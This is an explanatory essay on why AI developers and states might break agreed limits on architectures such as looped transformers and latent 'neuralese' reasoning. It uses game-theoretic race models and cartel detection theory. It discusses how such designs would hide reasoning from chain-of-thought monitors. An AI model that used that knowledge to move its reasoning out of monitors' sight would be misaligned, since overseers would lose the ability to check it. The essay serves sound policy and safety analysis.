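# Competitive incentives to break agreed limits on AI architecture research

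## What limits on AI architecture are and who would have to keep them

An architecture limit is an agreed rule against researching, training or using certain designs of artificial intelligence. A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its parts and the way information passes between them. The case for limiting it starts from the observation that some designs leave a readable record of how a system reached its answer, while others leave very little.

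Such a rule would bind competitors, each of which might gain by adopting a forbidden design while the others held back. Each would also know that the others faced the same temptation. AI systems now do part of AI research, and they may find a better design after the parties have agreed not to use it. The strength of the temptation would then depend partly on how today's models reason.

### The transformer and its written reasoning

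Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, a design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The numbers pass through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens and then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model produces one new token, adds it to the text, and starts again from the first layer. Current frontier models have around 100 layers, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

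Information in a transformer can move up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones. It can return from the top layer to the bottom only through the token the model has just written. To solve a problem that needs more sequential steps than it has layers, the model must therefore write out intermediate results, called the chain of thought. Developers began training models to write long chains of thought because this made them better at hard problems. A safety benefit came as a by-product, since a person or a monitoring program could read the text.

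*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government, gives two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in text. The first is that a model may tend to write its reasoning down even when it does not need to, though further training could remove that tendency. The second is that on a long enough problem, a transformer has to write down some of its reasoning because it has nowhere else to store the intermediate steps. An architecture limit would protect only the second reason, because the first does not depend on architecture. Even then, the incriminating part of the reasoning need not appear in the text, and people can read the text only because models learn to use words from human writing.

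### Loops, latent reasoning and opaque serial depth

Researchers have already built models that carry their reasoning in internal numbers instead of text. This is called latent reasoning, though many people call it "neuralese". One published method, COCONUT, feeds the numbers from the end of one pass through the model straight into the start of the next, without converting them to a word.

Recurrent depth is a milder change. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, passes information through the same layers several times before it produces each token. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an ordinary transformer with four layers takes four steps to produce a token. If layers 2 and 3 run three times before layer 4, the path becomes 1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4, which is eight steps, although the model still has only four layers to store. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating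 a new security dilemma*, compares this to an assembly line on which a few workstations handle the same product repeatedly.

The number of steps between one readable token and the next is, roughly, the model's opaque serial depth: four for the ordinary model and eight for the looped one. Layers make a poor unit for a formal rule, though, since engineers can disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations instead. They treat the network as a circuit whose gates each perform one simple operation on at most two numbers. Adding up four numbers, for instance, has depth two, because two pairs can be added at the same time and their sums afterwards. The depth of a function *f* is then

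depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of length(*P*)),

where *C* ranges over the circuits that compute *f* and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. The restriction on size rules out a gigantic lookup table of every possible answer. To get from depth to opaque depth, one marks the points in the computation that a person can read and measures only the stretches between them. Finding the true minimum is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds, which run from 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models to 11,662 for the largest.

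Their analysis also shows that the measure grows differently in different designs. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *D* the length of each token's list of numbers and *C* the number of reasoning steps in a latent chain of thought. The row on looped transformers is based on work by Redwood Research, a safety research group. The last column applies the formulas to the four-layer model over 1,000 tokens or latent steps. It counts steps from layer to layer or token to token and ignores the logarithms.

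| Design | Opaque serial depth | Four-layer example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L*(log *T* + log *D*), up to a constant | 4 |
| Transformer that runs its whole stack twice | twice the above | 8 |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | (*L* + *T*) log *D*, up to a constant | about 1,000 |
| Latent chain of thought | *L* × *C* × (log *T* + log *D*), up to a constant | 4,000 |
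| Opaque memory that persists between conversations | no bound in these terms | no bound |

Looping twice is thus a small change compared with latent reasoning. Astral Codex Ten points out that the looped model in the example hides no more steps than an ordinary eight-layer transformer, and nobody has proposed banning extra layers. Redwood Research accepts the arithmetic but is more concerned, because depth has grown slowly in openly published models. Even doubling it through loops would equal years of ordinary growth, and a developer with a working loop can run it more times.

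Any such measure depends on what people agree to call readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting a written token as readable if its meaning comes from the model's early training on human material, even if the text later becomes garbled. The Redwood group admits that the results are sometimes odd. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high figure, which the group attributes to a flaw in its definition. Text diffusion models, which repeatedly revise a whole passage, can get a low figure even though their intermediate drafts may be hard to follow. Parties to a limit would have to settle such cases in advance or argue later about whether someone had broken it.

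### Why anyone would limit a design

Safety tools suit the systems they were developed on. A program that scans a model's written reasoning won't work if the model reasons in numbers instead of text (latent reasoning), and an investigator can't use an AI agent's stored notes to reconstruct an incident in the same way if those notes aren't text. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They concluded that current oversight depends on properties that AI systems just happen to have, and listed more than twenty ways those properties could erode. For example, future systems might store memories as numbers or keep changing their own parameters between sessions. The report's findings are informed judgements, and the experts disagreed on whether latent reasoning will become the norm.

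Readable reasoning is the clearest current case for a limit, because a model's architecture directly affects how well a safety tool works. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers some experimental support for the link, reporting that some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without any chain of thought. It also reports that better text prediction has the same effect, and every developer pursues that under any architecture. If that is right, a limit that everybody kept would slow the loss of monitorability without stopping it. The study relied on admittedly imperfect proxies, so the size of either effect on real monitoring remains uncertain.

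Korbak and colleagues want developers to protect readable reasoning, but they also warn that firm commitments to preserve it in its current form could block better methods, such as training that corrects the reasoning itself. They add that some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. Neither point seems to defeat the case for a limit, but both mean that a careful party should be willing to give up less for one.

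### Limits on research, training and use

A rule against a design could apply to research, training or use. A limit on research would forbid people to investigate the design. A limit on training would allow small experiments but forbid anyone to build a large model based on the results. A limit on use would allow people to build the large model but not to deploy it.

Recent decisions by AI companies, though not about architecture, show that a company can limit one stage of its work without limiting the others. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Its smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI has paused internal training and, separately, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Limits at the research stage are so far only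 suggestions. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that governments encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest research once automated research passes a danger threshold.

How easily a party could break a limit depends heavily on whether the limit covers use, training or research. If it covered only use, a company could train the forbidden model without deploying it, and would then need only to decide to deploy it to break the limit. Under a limit on training, the company would first have to train the model, which is expensive and fairly conspicuous, but it would still know from its experiments roughly what it was giving up. A limit on research would prevent it from learning this, but a forbidden experiment on a few chips looks much like a permitted one, and the basic papers on looped and latent designs have been public since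 2024 and 2025.

Timing also affects what a rule can refer to. Monitorability tests can be run only once a model exists, but an inspector could work out opaque serial depth before training began, because it follows from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned use. This is one reason some proposals would set rules on designs and others on measured results.

### Firms, states and open-source communities

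Defecting means breaking an agreed limit, openly or in secret, while others may still be keeping it. Three kinds of party could defect, and each would gain something different.

Recurrent depth appeals to firms for commercial reasons, since it lets a developer get more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). A firm that passes up such savings bears what researchers call a monitorability tax, the extra cost or lost performance of keeping its model monitorable. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the tax is. Astral Codex Ten asked a language model, which estimated that doubling the layers by looping gains 0.03 of a model generation, against about 0.25 for doubling them with real layers. This guess deserves little weight, but there are reasons to expect the tax to be modest. A loop repeats the knowledge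 already in its layers without adding any. It also uses computing power that could have gone to more written reasoning. And developers cannot yet train a model to loop without end, because models learn to reason largely from human text.

States would want power and security. Fist and colleagues argue that a longer American lead over China in AI would buy time to manage risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. They use this argument to support policies that would extend the lead, not to justify cheating on an agreement. But the same reasoning would tempt a government that had signed a limit and then learned of a design that could extend its lead or help it catch up. States would also have to enforce the limit on their own companies, so a government that wanted to defect could stop enforcing it.

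Open-source communities are the most loosely organized of the three, and include volunteers, university groups and companies that publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. A design that does more with a smaller model should especially appeal to them, since many have little computing power and a strong release brings users and reputation. Some published models have already moved partway toward such designs. Redwood Research finds that Kimi-K3 has a markedly higher opaque serial depth per layer than standard transformers, and calls the change somewhat concerning. No single body could sign an agreement for such a community. A limit on use would bind it least of all, since anyone with a copy of a published model can choose how to run it.

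Some of these actors might never accept a limit. An outsider is a firm, state or open-source group that can build advanced AI but has not agreed to the limit. It cannot defect because it promised nothing, but its progress means that those who did agree lose more by complying.

Parties may give up little when they first sign, because the easiest designs to renounce are those that seem to offer little. On present evidence, looped and latent models may be of that kind. Automated research, in which AI systems propose, run and assess the experiments, could quickly change that. The central question is therefore what happens when automated research finds a forbidden design that works better. OpenAI forecasts that AI-accelerated development will sharpen competition among both developers and nations, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI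 is one of those competitors, so it knows the pressure at first hand and also has an interest in how governments respond to it.

No binding agreement on AI architecture has come to light as of December 2026, so there is no actual case to study. The closest equivalents are informal norms and voluntary pledges. Korbak and colleagues asked developers only to consider whether to proceed with a design that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and to document the decision if they deployed it. OpenAI's Astra, which reportedly uses recurrent depth, has since strained even that expectation. Under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, OpenAI has arranged for four outside organisations to assess its models from inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, this falls short of the employee-level access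 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised earlier that month. California's new safety measures and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, were still proposals on 20 November, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) described them in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that voluntary steps by individual companies were not enough and that only a law could secure wide compliance.

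## Models of a single choice to keep or break a limit

There is no binding agreement to observe, so a formal model is the closest available test of whether parties would keep an architecture limit. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, treat the temptation to abandon readable reasoning as a coordination problem among developers. A game-theoretic model of such a problem specifies the players, the choices open to each, and what each player receives from every combination of choices. In the simplest models, each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Repeated play, where a player can punish an earlier defection, requires different models.

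### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two firms have agreed not to use a certain design. Each can comply or defect, so each faces four possible payoffs: the reward *R* if both comply, the temptation *T* if it defects alone, the punishment *P* if both defect, and the sucker's payoff *S* if it complies alone.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm receives its highest payoff, *T*, if it breaks the limit while its rival keeps it. It receives *R* if both keep the limit, *P* if both break it, and *S* if it keeps the limit while its rival breaks it, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Each firm does better by breaking the limit whatever its rival does, since *T* > *R* and *P* > *S*. Both firms therefore break it and receive *P*, although both would have preferred *R*.

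In an assurance game, *R* > *T* ≥ *P* > *S*, so a firm does best to comply if it expects its rival to comply, and to defect if it expects its rival to defect. The game is also known as the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Writers on AI sometimes call it a trust dilemma or a coordination game. Mutual compliance and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone.

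An agreement has to change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, for example with a fine for cheating, whereas in an assurance game it only has to give each side enough confidence that the other will comply.

### How a shared danger changes the game

An invented example shows how one game can turn into the other. Two firms each earn 10 while both comply. A firm that defects alone gains 6 from its lead, and its rival loses 8. If both defect, neither gets a lead and each earns 10. Each defection also has an independent probability *p* of causing a disaster in which each firm loses 100.

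A lone defection thus costs each firm 100*p* on average. If both defect, the probability of disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)², which equals 2*p* − *p*². The four payoffs are:

- *R* = 10
- *T* = 16 − 100*p*
- *S* = 2 − 100*p*
- *P* = 10 − 100(2*p* − *p*²)

| *p* | Both comply (*R*) | Defects alone (*T*) | Both defect (*P*) | Complies alone (*S*) | When defecting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10 | 12 | 2.16 | −2 | always |
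| 0.08 | 10 | 8 | −5.36 | −6 | only if the rival defects |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6 | −9 | −8 | never |

At *p* = 0.04 the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at *p* = 0.08 they are in an assurance game. At *p* = 0.10 a firm should comply even if it is certain that its rival will defect. Against a rival that complies, defecting gains a firm 6 but adds 100*p* to the expected damage, so it is worthwhile only when *p* is below 0.06. Against a rival that defects, defecting avoids a loss of 8 but adds 100*p*(1 − *p*) to the expected damage, so it is worthwhile only when *p* is below about 0.088.

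Between those boundaries, the trust a firm needs in its rival varies widely. At *p* = 0.08, a firm should comply if it thinks its rival is at least 24 per cent likely to do so. That threshold rises to 60 per cent at *p* = 0.07 and 96 per cent at *p* = 0.061. An assurance game near the lower boundary is therefore almost as hard to solve as a prisoner's dilemma, and calling a race an assurance game means little without stating how much trust the firms need.

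All this assumes that the firms agree about *p*, and they may well not. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. The danger of an untried architecture must be at least as hard to judge. Heads of AI companies already describe the broader risk of an AI takeover differently. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman has said only that the figure is not zero.

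Suppose firm A believes that *p* is 0.04, firm B believes that it is 0.08, and each knows the other's view. A defects whatever B does. B would comply if it could trust A to do the same, but it expects A to defect, and its expected payoff is then slightly better from defecting (−5.36) than from complying (−6). Both firms therefore defect, and the more optimistic one has in effect decided for both. If B believed that *p* was 0.10, it would comply anyway, but A would still break the limit and gain the lead it wanted.

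Both firms may break the limit even if they agree about *p*. If both estimate *p* at 0.07, but each thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the other estimates it at 0.04, both will break the limit. Public evidence about a design's danger can therefore help without changing either firm's own estimate, because it changes what each thinks the other believes.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and each corresponds to part of the example. High trust means that a firm thinks its rival is more likely to comply. Shared upside is a larger payoff when both comply, and shared downside is a worse payoff when both defect. Low exposure means that a firm loses little by complying alone (the 8), and low advantage means that it gains little by defecting alone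 (the 6). These factors aren't interchangeable. At *p* = 0.04, a firm defects even if it is certain that its rival will comply, so more trust can't lead it to comply unless the temptation falls below the reward.

### Races in which developers choose how much safety to give up

A developer can also give up only some safety, for example by looping a few layers or shortening the tests on a new design. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and much later work builds on it. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

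A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable one by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. It also adds *ε* to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. The two effects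 balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1.

In the second condition, each team knows only its own capability *x*, and the equilibrium safety level is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Weak teams therefore take the most risk. In the third condition, everyone knows everything, and the leading team's safety level *s* depends on its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. If it concedes, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Conceding is at least as good when *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e* and takes almost no precautions when its lead is very small.

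Knowledge of a rival's capability can raise the danger. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, the formulas give a zero chance of disaster when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both capabilities are public. When enmity and *μ* are both 0.5, however, the chance of disaster is lower with public knowledge (67 per cent) than with private knowledge (78 per cent).

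Enmity always raises the risk. Adding teams usually does too. In the no-knowledge case with *μ* = 2 and full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 per cent. Adding teams doesn't raise the risk when knowledge is private and *μ* is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

For architecture, the most useful part of the model is probably *μ*. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage, though they doubt that anyone can do much to change *μ*, since the technology largely determines it. A limit on designs is an attempt at such steering. If automated research then finds a forbidden design that works much better, taking risks brings a larger advantage, and the model predicts lower safety across all teams.

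#### When knowledge of rivals is dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score wins for certain, even if the margin is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

Pr(*i* wins) = exp(*mk*ᵢ) / [exp(*mk*ᵢ) + exp(*mk*ⱼ)].

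The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit the model approaches the older one. At *m* = 6 the leader wins about 65 per cent of the time with a lead of 0.1 and about 95 per cent with a lead of 0.5.

In this model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the plotted case, with enmity at 0.9, the ranking reverses at *m* = 6. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety in order to win. The second effect is stronger when small advantages decide the race. When luck matters more, cutting safety does little to help a state win, and public knowledge is safer. Complete ignorance, including of one's own capability, is never more dangerous than private knowledge.

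Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. The Sputnik launch of 1957 showed the United States that its rival was just ahead, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme that he had given low priority. In the missile race, by contrast, Soviet boasts concealed a small arsenal. American planners thought they were far behind and built quickly, and by 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the fit doesn't test it. They also admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify.

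They do suggest that decisiveness is likely to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. A looped transformer fits that description better than an unfamiliar design, since engineers know roughly what extra effort will achieve. If so, inspectors enforcing a limit on loops should report whether each developer complies without revealing how close the developers are to one another. For an unfamiliar design, openness about progress might do more good than harm.

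### Whether the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma

Much of the recent debate concerns superintelligence, a larger prize than a better architecture. The term means AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly every cognitive task. People who want the United States to be the first to build it argue that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so no state could safely hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would give this advantage, but try to use that premise to refute the conclusion.

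They give three reasons why racing is dangerous. A rival that believed it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to overpower a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it, and haste would make that more likely. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. These dangers are great enough that each state would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is more than one in nine.

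Another of their examples is much less encouraging. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it abstains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. The United States will then build, and on these numbers it would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent confident that China would too. The situation can still be a trust dilemma, but it requires a great deal of trust. Katzke and Futerman reply that verification can supply much of that trust, and that the confidence needed falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens.

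The premise that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence, and others who think espionage would soon erase any lead. Without a decisive advantage, there is less reason to race, but also less reason to fear a preventive attack. They add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A leader who does so may see only the ordinary gains from better AI, in which case a prisoner's dilemma would describe the choice better. A leader who expected to control the system might not see the concentration of power as a drawback.

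The argument may not apply to architecture research. A better design may give a firm only a cheaper model and a few months' advantage, rather than dominance over its rivals. The dangers that make restraint attractive would then be smaller too. Katzke and Futerman expect controls on AI in general to fail because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence because it would need enormous, visible data centres, but they concede that control would become harder if better algorithms greatly reduced the scale required, as a more efficient architecture could.

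#### Newer models of the same choice

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, derive a condition that separates the two games. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can stand in for people at most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The first to succeed receives *A* and the second *B*. If one accelerates and the other does not, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected cost *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

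(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game when *c* is larger. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place 20, and the slower country wins 30 per cent of the time. Accelerating alone then gains 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the shared cost must exceed 16 before mutual caution becomes stable.

In this model a country always wants to accelerate if its rival does, however large *c* is, because the first country to accelerate has already imposed the full harm on both. In the invented example, a second defection added to the danger, so there was a third outcome in which a firm complies even if its rival does not. It is unclear which assumption suits architecture. If one widely used opaque model would do most of the harm, a firm has little reason to keep to the limit once a rival has deployed one. But if every such model is a separate hazard, complying still protects everyone, including the firm.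 Emery-Xu and colleagues show that how the danger is divided also matters. In one extension, overall safety is a weighted average of the two states' choices, so each state suffers only part of the harm from its own shortcuts. With equal weights, enmity at 0.9 and neither state knowing its capability, a state that was already taking some risk cuts its safety level by a further 45 per cent.

The LessWrong post gives a simpler threshold. If winning has value *W*, doom has value −*D* and a pause has value zero, then building alone is better than pausing only while the probability of doom is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, it is 1 per cent. The author concludes that an agreement is feasible in principle above the threshold. But just above it, each side would need to be almost certain that the other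 would comply, as in the invented example at *p* = 0.061. A commenter objected that someone who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning far more highly than the post assumes.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include the gap between a leader and a laggard. Their paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. A state can pause, which carries no risk, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. They sort the results into four "worlds":

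- In *safe harmony*, both states pause whatever the other does.
- In *trust*, each pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- In *preemption*, both race.
- In *subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

When two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low (0.1), Roussel and colleagues' formulas put the states in preemption unless a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in the world of trust, and above that they are in safe harmony. These figures depend heavily on the 15 per cent risk from racing, which Roussel and colleagues take from surveys of experts. If the risk were 5 per cent, a mutual pause would require a catastrophe 2.9 times as bad as a win is good, even though racing in their model would then also add less speed.

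Subversion is the most troubling case for a limit. When the leader would win 95 per cent of evenly fought races, it pauses regardless, but the laggard keeps racing as long as a catastrophe is less than 3.9 times as bad as a win is good. A laggard may be more careful if the two sides are less hostile. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard facing a moderately adversarial rival uses a dangerous technology only once it has caught up.

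*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also published by RAND, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. These models therefore agree on the direction of the effect, but they are much less useful for estimating its size. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues also do not model states that disagree about the danger, which both leave to future work. In the invented example, that disagreement was enough to make the limit fail.

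### How the length of a lead changes the payoff

The term for what a party gains by moving first differs between models. Armstrong and colleagues call it enmity, Roussel and colleagues call it the winner's advantage, and Abraham and colleagues write it as *A* − *B*. In each model, the temptation to defect grows with the gap between first and second place. For a new architecture, that gap depends mainly on how long the lead lasts.

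If the defector's gain and its rival's loss in the invented example are both proportional to the length of the lead, the boundaries move as follows.

| Length of lead | Defector gains | Rival loses | Always defect if *p* is below | Never defect if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as long | 12 | 16 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| As before | 6 | 8 | 0.06 | 0.088 |
| Half as long | 3 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.042 |
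| Rival copies at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At *p* = 0.04 the original firms were in a prisoner's dilemma. Halving the lead puts them in an assurance game, where a firm needs only 14 per cent confidence that its rival will keep the limit in order to keep it too. Reducing the winner's advantage has a similar effect in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Once that advantage falls below about 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, a mutual pause between evenly matched states is stable, however mild the catastrophe.

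A limit is hardest to keep when breaking it would give a firm a lasting lead. This could happen if the first firm to break it used its better model to find the next improvement before anyone caught up, so that each advance led to another. Katzke and Futerman argue similarly that a gradual gain by one state lets others keep pace, so only a very rapid or discontinuous leap would give it decisive superiority. A brief lead may still be tempting if a few months are enough to win large customers or set a standard.

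Fast imitation weakens the temptation to defect because the defector gains less and a firm that complies risks less, since it can wait and copy the design if its rival cheats. If copying costs less than discovery, coming second may be better than coming first, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues mention but do not model. But imitation also raises the chance of disaster from *p* to 2*p* − *p*², because both firms use the forbidden design once the rival has copied it. A single defection can then end the limit for everyone, though a firm that foresees this has one more reason not to defect.

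The scope of a limit also affects how quickly firms could respond to a defection. If the limit covers only use, compliant firms could keep a trained model in reserve, so a firm that cheated would have only a short lead. Under a ban on research, they would have no such model and would have to start from whatever they could learn about the defector's, so they would lose more before catching up. The research ban makes the forbidden design harder to find, but it also increases the gain to a firm that finds and uses it.

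## Models of hidden cheating and mutual monitoring

The parties to an architecture limit would probably deal with one another for years, and each could stop complying once it learned that another had cheated. That threat can deter cheating even when the payoffs in any one month form a prisoner's dilemma, if the other parties would find out in time.

Economists worked out much of the theory by studying cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high and must stop their members from secretly undercutting them. A member thinking of cheating on a safety agreement makes much the same calculation, although the public might want that agreement to succeed and wants cartels to fail. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, give two conditions for deterring cheating. Retaliation must cost the cheater more than it gains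 in the short term, and it must be in the other firms' interest to retaliate once cheating has occurred.

### How long cheating can stay hidden

Suppose a firm secretly starts using a forbidden design. Nobody notices for *k* months (the detection lag), and during that time the firm earns *g* more each month than it would by complying. The agreement then collapses, everyone uses the design, and from then on the firm earns *L* less each month than it did while complying. The firm values a payoff next month at *d* times the same payoff today, where the discount factor *d* is between 0 and 1.

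In today's terms, the firm gains

*g*(1 + *d* + … + *d*^(*k*−1)) = *g*(1 − *d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*)

while its cheating stays hidden, and afterwards loses

*L*(*d*^*k* + *d*^(*k*+1) + …) = *d*^*k* × *L*/(1 − *d*).

Complying is at least as good as cheating when the gain is no larger than the loss. Multiplying both by 1 − *d* gives

*g*(1 − *d*^*k*) ≤ *d*^*k* × *L*,

which is the same as *d*^*k* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*). Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, derive this condition for cartels whose members learn of price cuts late.

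If *g* is 3 and *L* is 2, *d*^*k* must be at least 0.6. At *d* = 0.98, the limit holds with a detection lag of up to 25 months, but at *d* = 0.90 it holds only with a lag of up to 4 months.

The monthly discount factor *d* reflects both interest rates and the chance that the contest will still be going on next month. A value of 0.90 would be implausibly low if it reflected interest rates alone, since it makes a payoff a year away worth 28 per cent of the same payoff today. But if *d* would otherwise be 0.98, an 8 per cent monthly chance that somebody gains a decisive lead lowers it to about 0.90. Faster automated research could make such a lead more likely to come soon. The losses meant to deter cheating might then never arrive, and a limit that could have survived two years of undetected cheating would survive only if somebody noticed the cheating within four months.

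Even this is too optimistic if the forbidden design helps decide who wins, because the calculation assumes that cheating doesn't affect how well a firm does when the contest ends. Suppose that each month of hidden cheating raises the firm's chance of winning a prize worth 300 by one percentage point. That adds 3 to *g*, and the tolerable lag at *d* = 0.90 falls from four months to two.

Detection may also depend on chance, as with random inspections. In a second version of their model, Overgaard and Møllgaard assume that rivals either spot a month's cheating at once, with probability *i*, or never learn of it. The agreement then holds if *d* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *iL*). The table applies both conditions to the same example.

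| Discount factor *d* | Monthly chance that the contest ends | Longest tolerable lag | Lowest tolerable chance of detection each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0% | 25 months | 3% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 9 months | 8% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 4 months | 17% |
| 0.80 | 18% | 2 months | 38% |
| 0.60 | 39% | 1 month | 100% |

Slow retaliation has the same effect as slow detection. Overgaard and Møllgaard quote the economist Jean Tirole as saying that firms that rarely deal with each other cannot punish a price cut soon. An AI developer that learned of a rival's forbidden model might have nothing comparable to release until it had trained its own, so *k* should include that wait too.

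Repetition can still make compliance worthwhile. In the invented example of two firms with *p* = 0.04, a firm gained 2 by defecting alone and lost 7.84 if both defected, so neither had reason to comply if they chose only once. If those payoffs recurred every month and *d* were 0.90, the firms could keep the limit even if defection took up to 15 months to detect. More parties make this harder. In the basic cartel model that Ivaldi and colleagues use, where a defector takes the whole market, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.67 with three and 0.8 with five.

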